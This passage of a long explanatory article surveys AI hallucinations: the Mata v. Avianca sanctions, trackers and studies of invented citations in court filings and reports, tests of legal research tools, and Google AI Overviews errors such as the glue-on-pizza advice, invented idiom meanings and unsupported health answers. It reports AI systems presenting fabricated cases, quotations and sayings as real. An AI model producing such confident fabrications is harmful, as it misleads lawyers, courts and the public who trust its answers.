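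That last argument is a good one against the idea that Schwartz planned a deception in February, but Castel's finding did not depend on such a plan. He relied on the principle of conscious avoidance, under which a person who is aware that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it is as culpable as one who knows it. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. It is unclear whether he did so before the March brief or before the April affidavit. He had also read Avianca's statement that it could not find the cases, and he understood from the April orders that the court had not found them either. The affidavit he then drafted for LoDuca mentioned neither his failed search nor ChatGPT. In May he wrote that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but under questioning he admitted that he had done hardly any other research.

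LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. He checked it for style and grammar, trusting Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years. He forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. When he needed more time to produce copies of the cases, he told the court that he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one who was away.

Castel found that LoDuca, who had not used ChatGPT, acted in bad faith earlier than Schwartz, who had. His findings against LoDuca begin with the brief of 1 March, because signing it without any inquiry was itself an act of bad faith. Those against Schwartz begin with the April affidavit, because "poor and sloppy research" alone, Castel wrote, would merely have been unreasonable.

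In his best-known remark, Judge Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi took this to mean that they might have escaped sanctions, though Castel did not say so. That reading is reasonable for Schwartz, since nearly everything held against him happened later, but LoDuca would still have had to explain the brief he had not read.

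Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom the six fake decisions falsely named as author. Every letter had to include the sanctions opinion, and each judge's letter also had to include the fake decision attributed to that judge. Castel did not order an apology because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He kept the penalty modest because its purpose was deterrence and he thought the lawyers were unlikely to do it again. They had no disciplinary record and had not acted for financial gain, he believed their remorse, and the case had drawn considerable publicity.

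Mata lost his case. Lexplug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary for law students, reports that Castel held the two-year limit to be a condition of having a claim, so bankruptcy could not pause it. ChatGPT's first answer, which cited no cases, was therefore also wrong about the law.

Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the worldwide publicity had an upside "in the form of deterrence". Willison also hoped the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but courts have since sanctioned many more for it.

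## Invented citations in court filings and official reports after 2023

People continued to cite cases invented by AI systems after Castel's ruling. Most of the evidence on how often courts caught these citations comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. While discussing the limits of language models in law in April 2025, he realised there was little data on their hallucinations (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He started a public list of court decisions, which judges, journalists and researchers now cite as a measure of the problem.

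### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. An opponent's accusation is not enough. As an exception, Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

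Charlotin's list held 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 206 in July, when Charlotin spoke to NPR (MPR News, 2025). By late January 2026 it held 912. The total was 1,455 on 17 May, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for 4 June. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 as of 10 October, and Robert gives 2,334 for 23 November. These totals imply that Charlotin was adding about two cases a day in the early summer of 2025, about five a day from January to October 2026, and three or four a day after that.

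Some entries in Charlotin's database differ greatly from *Mata v. Avianca*. At least four predate Judge Castel's ruling in that case, including one about a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court never established whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's citation checker found at least two. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a criminal case that did not exist. The judge accepted that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and punished nobody.

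By Vaquill's count, only 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers by October 2026 record a professional sanction. Many of the others record warnings or orders to explain. Other lists use different criteria. The British list described by Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," although he offers paid plans for his citation checker and so has a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

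### Why the count is not an error rate

The database can gain more cases each year even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Suppose people file 10,000 court documents written with AI in one year, 5% of them contain an invented citation, and judges notice one in ten of those and write about it. The database gains 50 cases. If people file 500,000 such documents a few years later and only 1% contain an invented citation, the database gains 500 cases at the same rate of detection. If judges have also become twice as likely to notice, it gains 1,000.

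These numbers are made up, and nobody has the real ones, but AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The count also depends on how hard people look. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he is still finding old ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models and legal authority, cites a tracker, evidently his, with 2,203 cases in October, of which 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. In late January, at least 50 of his 912 cases were from that month, so at most 862 were from earlier years. He must have added at least 77 older cases between then and October.

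A small change in a search tool can also make invented citations seem less common. Westlaw, one of the two main American legal databases, attaches a warning to decisions that mention invented citations, and a law librarian had set up an automatic alert to follow them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the alert stopped working when the wording of the warning changed. Anyone counting cases by that alert would have seen a sudden drop.

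The database is even less informative about particular models. Rulings come months after filings, so a decision from early 2026 may concern a model from 2025 or earlier. Most decisions don't identify the model. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's January list, 47 give the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Two of the other three name ChatGPT, one specifying GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the third is the Bloomberg Law case. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but this may only be because more lawyers use ChatGPT.

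The same caution applies now that the count is falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, since something has probably improved if more lawyers are using AI and fewer cases result. But lawyers may have learned to check citations, or judges may have tired of writing about fake ones. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and late additions will raise it.

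Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. This definition excludes invented quotations from real cases, so the results are a lower bound.

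The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The GPT-5.1 rate is about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate but more than five times the GPT-4o rate, a difference unlikely to be due to sampling error. Newer models therefore did not always fabricate less on this task.

The newer models also put more citations into each document, so users may encounter more fabrications than the percentages suggest. The cases they cite are also more obscure. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other courts, but the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. Bender had predicted in 2023 that the remaining failures would be of this kind.

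Liu and colleagues tested free models because people without a lawyer are likely to use them, so the results may not hold for the best paid models from the same period or for anything released since GPT-5.1. The results don't contradict the Stanford finding about invented references to papers, which concerns later models and a different kind of reference. Gubailovsky reports that nearly half of the weaknesses in that study disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

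### Who files them

Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data, downloaded on 9 October 2025, and counted 160 such cases and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. A year later Vaquill counted 885 and 587. The total grew more than fivefold, but the share of cases involving people without a lawyer rose only from 58% to 60%.

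Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the 129 firms and public offices behind the cases involving lawyers. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than a thousand lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35, while 15 fit neither description. She concludes that the typical offender is a small practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff.

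Pfefferkorn's findings describe the cases that came to light, but they don't show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a fake citation than one in a large firm. To show that, she would need to know how many lawyers of each kind use AI and how many filings they make. A difference is plausible, though, because a large firm has the databases that Schwartz's firm lacked and junior staff to check citations in them. Some lawyers also appear repeatedly. Pfefferkorn found one family lawyer whom courts called out in four cases within 30 days.

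Well-resourced law firms can also file false citations. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, filed an urgent brief with more than 40 of them, including nonexistent cases and misquoted authorities, according to freeCodeCamp. The opposing lawyers noticed, and the firm had to write to the judge.

Schwartz had mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine, but by 2026 a search engine could show invented cases to people who had not set out to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had relied on an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

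### False quotations from real cases

Charlotin labels errors by type, mainly fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources, and a case can have more than one type. Of the 50 newest entries in his January 2026 list, 47 involved fabricated material, nearly always a court decision. Seventeen involved a misrepresented source and ten a false quotation. In 26 of the 50, fabrication was the only type of error.

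A month later, Elrod (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, rather than fake cases, which are easier to recognise. Fake cases were still far more common in the database's January entries. But the database will undercount false quotations, perhaps badly, because somebody has to read the decision to discover them, whereas a judge can discover a fake case just by looking it up.

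Neither Pfefferkorn nor Vaquill broke the errors down by type and year, so their figures don't show whether the mix of errors has changed. *Mata v. Avianca* already included every type, with ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations listed in Charlotin's entry.

Better checking could change the mix of errors in filings even if the models stayed the same. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report planting errors in excerpts from old briefs and asking GPT-5, equipped with legal search tools, to find them. It caught all the non-existent citations, but only 83% of the altered quotations and 84% of the misdescribed rulings. A lawyer who ran such a check would remove the fake cases but leave some of the other errors in place. The lawyer would also face false alarms, since the paper's overall scores imply that more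 than half of GPT-5's warnings were mistaken.

The brief in *Fletcher* is a good example of errors that a simple look-up does not catch. Robert Fletcher had sued over a car loan that he said an identity thief took out in his name. The trial judge found that his lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had barely investigated the claim, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 towards the other side's legal fees. Jaffer appealed, and his colleague Heather Hersh filed a reply brief.

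The appeals court found 16 fabricated quotations in the brief. One was attributed to the opponent's own brief and the other 15 to court decisions, including "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", supposedly from the Supreme Court. The quotations sounded like something a judge might write, and they all helped Jaffer. The brief also contained five other serious misstatements, such as citing a decision as having reversed a sanction that it had actually affirmed. The court did not identify any of the cited decisions as invented, so someone who only checked that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

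Hersh first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which ones, she named four free databases and two AI products, Casetext and vLex. The judges checked the case summaries in the free databases and could not find the quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe this explanation and ordered her to pay $2,500. Despite their thorough investigation, they never established which tool had produced the errors, so the errors can't be attributed to a particular model. The firm had already won the appeal six weeks earlier, when the court set aside the order against Jaffer.

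Elrod wrote that the problem "is getting worse—not better", and cited Charlotin's count, which then stood at 239 cases involving American lawyers. She was right about the courts' workload at the time, but this is weak evidence about the models. She also noted that her colleague Higginbotham, one of the three judges named in the fake *Varghese* decision, does sometimes sit on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor.

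Anthropic's own lawyers made a milder mistake of this kind in 2025. Music publishers had sued the company over song lyrics, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, and one of its data scientists gave expert evidence that cited an article in a statistics journal. The publishers' lawyers could not find the article and told the judge that it appeared to be an AI invention. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, replied that the article was real. One of the firm's lawyers had given Claude a link to it and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed the errors, and the judge struck out the part of the evidence that relied on the article.

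Unlike Schwartz, Latham & Watkins had already found its source, and the correct title and authors were available at the link. Claude still made up a plausible title and authors. The damage was smaller because a reader could follow the link to the real article. Pfefferkorn notes that her figures exclude the case because Charlotin had filed it under experts instead of lawyers.

### Legal research tools with retrieval

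Companies that sell legal databases presented retrieval as the solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main runs, so that they could not choose the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

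"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" reports tests of Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times and granted it only after they had published their first results, so they tested that tool in late May. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so the category covered much more than invented cases. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing sources for its main points.

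| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, changes the ranking. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, it was wrong or misleading almost half the time. Its error rate across all questions looks similar to that of Lexis+ AI because it gave so few complete answers. The tool searches only a limited set of guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which explains many of the gaps.

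Most of the published examples involve real documents that the tool misread. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the United States Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. It also described several rulings as the opposite of what the courts had decided. Lexis+ AI cited a real opinion by another judge when asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. LexisNexis could still call that citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that it linked to a real decision.

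All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which Magesh and colleagues tested without access to any documents. But they had told GPT-4 "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discourages answers such as "I don't know", so the comparison probably overstates how much retrieval reduces hallucination. The questions also weren't a random sample of what lawyers ask, and a lawyer with simpler questions might have seen fewer errors.

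Writers still cite the hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, although the products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, but in June 2026 UNC Law Library wrote in the present tense that such systems hallucinate at these rates, and *Commit or Abstain?* cited them in October. Charlotin reviewed the companies' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

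In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems rather than commercial products. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models and answered 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of their answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, made such claims in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection.

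Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 reduced faulty answers on both sets of questions when the system used the simpler search method, which matches keywords. With the other method, faulty answers rose from 20% to 36% on data protection and from 10% to 22% on the civil code. One reason may be that GPT-5 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to make an error.

The paper's exact percentages are doubtful. Its stricter count, which includes only contradicted claims, should never be higher than the first count, but for the best system on the civil code it is 17%, compared with 8% for the first. Das and colleagues do show that retrieval with a recent model can still produce unsupported answers.

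In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of invented citations remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as Vaquill quotes it.

### Reports and papers outside court

Government reports have no opposing lawyer with a reason to check their citations, as court briefs do, so finding errors depends on curious readers. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government about 440,000 Australian dollars to review its system for penalising jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. After the government published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte admitted using AI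 and agreed to refund part of its fee, as Willison noted. The government said that the recommendations had not changed, but it is unclear how much they had relied on the nonexistent works.

Deloitte's corrected report named the model as GPT-4o. One release of GPT-4o invented 1.23% of its citations, the lowest rate in the ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues. Even at that rate, and assuming errors are independent, an unchecked report with 100 references would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one invented reference.

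KPMG, another large consultancy, had a similar problem in June 2026. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (2026) describes a report about AI that contained many hallucinations.

Scientific papers allow a more systematic count, because researchers can check every reference without waiting for a complaint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 non-existent references. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This count isn't affected by judges looking harder from one year to the next, but it still depends on how many authors use AI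 and how many of them check its references.

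## Google AI Overviews, from glue on pizza in 2024 to later accuracy tests

In May 2024 Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States who used its search engine. These are short summaries, written by a language model, that appear at or near the top of the results page. They use retrieval, the technique behind the legal research tools. Within days people were sharing an Overview that recommended putting glue on pizza. Google's embarrassing mistake with Bard had appeared in an advertisement, whereas anyone could get a bad Overview by searching. Google adds the summaries to ordinary searches, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Overviews had more than two billion users a month by August 2026.

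### From a search to a summary

Google shows an Overview for only some searches. It doesn't publish how it chooses them, but the wording clearly matters. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

When Google shows an Overview, its usual ranking systems help find relevant pages, and a customised Gemini model then summarises them. Google places the summary above the ordinary results and links to the sources, often to the exact passage that should support a sentence.

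This outline comes from Google, and outsiders can only partly check it. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so an Overview draws on more than the links below it.

An AI Overview can go wrong at each step. Google can show one when the web has nothing reliable to summarise, or its search engine can pick a bad page. The model can also misread a good page or add a claim that none of the pages contains, though only the added claim is clearly a fabrication.

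### The forum joke and the satirical article

Google's AI Overview gave the glue advice in reply to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" (Gruber, 2024). It first suggested mixing the cheese into the sauce, then recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for extra tackiness.

404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue advice to a comment that a Reddit user of that name had posted 11 years earlier. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes the comment, in which the user said the glue would "add a little unique flavor" and named a favourite brand of school glue. Fortune (2024) noted that the Overview matched the comment almost word for word.

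Google's search engine could find Reddit threads before Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its content, and an Overview can draw on any page in the search index. The deal therefore isn't needed to explain the advice, although 404 Media connected the two, as its headline suggests.

An AI Overview answered the query "how many rocks should i eat" with a recommendation, attributed to geologists at UC Berkeley, to eat at least one small rock a day for its minerals and vitamins. The Journal (2024) found that the Overview cited ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, and that the text came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. ResFrac had republished the article in 2021 because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of one of ResFrac's advisers.

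*Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), in the version on ResFrac's website, is obviously a joke to a human reader. It recommends hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream and ends with people in hospital after trying to eat boulders. Google's AI Overview repeated the recommendation as if it were real, and The Journal found that it also cited the article's fictional doctor.

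Some of the content in these answers did not come from the satire. The version Gruber quotes also warned that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine, a caution that ResFrac's page does not contain. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* describes repeating the search and getting a recommendation of one to three rocks a day. The model was evidently rewording the joke each time.

### Google's account of 30 May 2024

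Google published an explanation on 30 May. Gizmodo's *Google Explains Why It Suggested Adding Glue to Your Pizza* attributes it to Liz Reid, the head of Google Search.

Reid blamed the rocks answer on a "data void", a topic with very little good material on the web. Practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any website discussed the question seriously. ResFrac's page was one of the few that addressed it, and the Overview "faithfully linked" to it. She attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or "troll-y" posts in discussion forums, though she said forums were often a good source of first-hand information. In a small number of other cases, she wrote, Overviews had misread the language on a page.

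Reid also complained of a very large number of faked screenshots. She said that Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Platformer agreed that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, but said this hardly seemed to matter when Google really was telling people to eat rocks. The fakes do matter for counting failures, because a tally of that month's viral screenshots would include errors that Google never made.

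Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited the use of satire, and restricted forum posts and similar material where they could lead to misleading advice. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of search where they had not helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. Most of these changes affect when an Overview appears or which pages it uses, so they could prevent many errors without improving the model's ability to recognise jokes.

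Reid claimed that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" as other products based on language models might. Her reason was that Google had built them to show only information backed up by top web results.

The claim is fair for the glue advice if hallucinating means inventing, because a person wrote the comment and the model repeated it. The Daily Dot had made much the same point a week earlier. The advice still counts as a hallucination in the broader sense, and either way the person searching received a confident falsehood. The Overview arguably made it more believable. A reader of the Reddit thread would have seen a joke from somebody with a rude username, while the Overview presented it as a cooking tip. The advice also met Google's stated standard, because a web page supported it.

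Reid wrote that Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique searches that produced an Overview. Those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so an Overview with the wrong date for a battle would not count as a violation. She also wrote that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page at the top of the results, but Google gave no accuracy figure for either. It repeated the comparison in April 2025 and January 2026.

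### Glue again, then made-up idioms

The glue advice reappeared within two weeks. Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an Overview that answered the question. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reports that the Overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result.

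The first glue answer drew on a Reddit comment that recommended glue, but this one drew on a news article that accurately reported Google's recommendation. The model kept the quantity and dropped the context, much as Bard may have dropped a qualification from NASA's announcement. Filtering out jokes and forum posts would not have prevented this error.

McMillen's question did assume that glue belongs on pizza, and few people would ask it in earnest. The Overview had also disappeared by the time other reporters tried the search. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reported no Overview, but a featured snippet suggested "an eighth of a cup". Google had used the accuracy of featured snippets as its benchmark. 9to5Google concluded that Google had switched off Overviews for that search and similar ones.

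Google was by then showing far fewer Overviews, though estimates differ widely. Roytburg cites the marketing firm BrightEdge, which saw their frequency fall from 84% of searches to 15%, while Android Authority reports a fall from 27% to 11%. Google disputed BrightEdge's figures because they came from a narrow set of searches. Withholding an Overview, like a chatbot declining to answer, can be the right decision. With fewer Overviews, the public would have seen fewer mistakes in the summer of 2024 even if each Overview was as likely to be wrong as before.

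In April 2025 users discovered that if they typed any phrase into Google and added the word "meaning", AI Overviews would explain it as an established saying. The best-known example is "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the Overview explained that you can't deceive someone again after tricking them once. Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a phrase he had just made up. The Overview described it as a "saying" about how someone harmless or well-intentioned cannot stop a destructive event.

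These answers were fabrications. Willison's phrase was minutes old, so no joke or satirical article could have been the source. Android Authority tested its own phrases for *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) and got explanations even though a notice on the same page said Google had found no results for the exact words.

The Overview falsely presented the phrase as a real idiom. Guessing what an unfamiliar phrase might mean is fine, and the guess about the badger is quite good. The same interpretation would have been both honest and useful if the Overview had included a note that the saying did not seem to exist.

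Google replied that when a search is nonsensical or has a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available. It repeated that Overviews show information "backed up by top web results", which cannot have been true of the swan example. Eleven months earlier, the company had announced better detection of nonsensical searches. The idioms show that Overviews could still make things up when retrieval found nothing, which is when Google's 2024 explanation gave the least reason to expect any answer. People were trying to trick the system, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often Overviews fabricate in ordinary use.

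### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to measure how accurate Overviews were. The Times published its article on the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted it as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi described its method separately.

Oumi took its searches from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Its software typed each question into Google, tried again several times if no Overview appeared, and saved the Overview along with the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the Overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

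Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. Each round covered 4,326 searches. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share with at least one claim that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers in each group:

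| Overviews in Oumi's test | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links support every claim | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links do not support every claim | 31% | 51% |
| Not correct | 15% | 9% |

(Oumi gives 39% for the first group in February, probably because of rounding.) Between the two rounds, the share of answers that did not give the right fact fell by two-fifths, but the share that a careful reader could have confirmed by following the links also fell, by a quarter. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked the Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

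The accuracy test checked only the fact in the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that passed because it gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, even though it gave the wrong date of death. An unsupported claim may also be true. Oumi compared the Overviews with the cited passages rather than the full pages, and acknowledged that Gemini may use other text from those pages, or sources that Google doesn't list. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers than Gemini 2, each would also have had more chances to include an unsupported detail.

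The wrong answers in the Times article arose in several ways. One Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one had no date, one was vague, and the third was a Wikipedia article that gave both years, so the error came at least partly from a source. Another Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar mistake about a river in North Carolina, in which Google found the right tourism site but misread it.

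Oumi's published results do not separate false answers from refusals to answer. They also leave out searches that produced no Overview, although withholding one may be the best response to a hard question. The test therefore shows that Google's product got more facts right, but not whether it became better at declining to answer questions it would have got wrong.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He said SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for.

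Mistakes in the answer key would make Overviews look less accurate than they are. These mistakes matter more as accuracy rises. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for a third of the 9% that Oumi marked as incorrect. But the answer key was the same in both rounds, so its mistakes can't easily explain the improvement. They are even less likely to explain the fall in support, because Oumi measured that against the links.

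Google prefers its own fact-checked set, which contains about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. It asked readers to decide whether it was valid to criticize a test of Google's product for not using Google's own questions.

Adriance's other objection is stronger. The Decoder points out that OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and designed them for models without web access. Everyday searches are often easier, so an Overview may do better on them. SimpleQA also leaves out questions that have no short answer, such as those about symptoms, and an Overview may do worse on these.

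The use of AI judges adds more uncertainty. Oumi checked some of the judgments by hand, including those on a small sample of 25 accurate Overviews, in which HallOumi produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi's account calls the other judge GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, since its article about the study advertises its models. But a judge that was too strict in both rounds would have inflated both figures, and would not by itself produce a rise from 37% to 56%.

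According to the Times, Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and said that Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results. Retrieval probably does help a good deal, but the error rates for Gemini 3 alone and for Overviews aren't strictly comparable. The Decoder thinks Google Search was running a less capable version of Gemini 3 at the time.

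### Error totals for all searches

The most widely repeated number from the study, tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, was an extrapolation by the Times, which reported that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. A nine per cent error rate on five trillion searches would produce 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. This assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

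Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a total of up to 225 billion errors a year from the same test. That is exactly half the total if every search showed an Overview, presumably because someone assumed that half of them do. Xu and colleagues observed Overviews in 13.7% of searches, which would bring the total to about 62 billion a year, or seven million an hour. But they sampled trending searches, more than half of them about sport, so their share isn't reliable for all searches either. The number of errors is surely very large, but nobody outside Google can say how large.

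### Claims checked against whole pages

Xu and colleagues tested Google's statement that Overviews generally don't hallucinate. They split the Overviews from their trending searches into 98,020 claims and had the model Grok 4.1 Fast compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Human reviewers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

The researchers found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. For example, one Overview stated that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

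Google may not be responsible for some of these failures. The researchers could not read pages on social media, and if all the doubtful claims in Overviews that cited such pages were supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Overviews about the weather also looked wrong when the forecast had changed before the researchers downloaded the page. On the other hand, the test could miss false claims such as the glue advice, because it checked whether sources supported a claim rather than whether the claim was true.

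The 11.0% is much lower than the third of claims that Oumi found unsupported, but the difference does not show that Overviews improved between February and April. Xu and colleagues used full pages and popular searches, while Oumi used passages and difficult searches. They conclude that Overviews perform better than critics often claim and worse than Google's public descriptions suggest, which seems right.

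### Health answers

The Guardian focused on searches where errors could do the most harm. Its article *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), published on 3 January, reported that an Overview had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reported that specialists called this the opposite of the standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying.

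Another Overview listed normal results for liver tests. According to the British diabetes charity DRWF, it gave many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were healthy. An answer like this can mislead even if every number comes from a respectable source.

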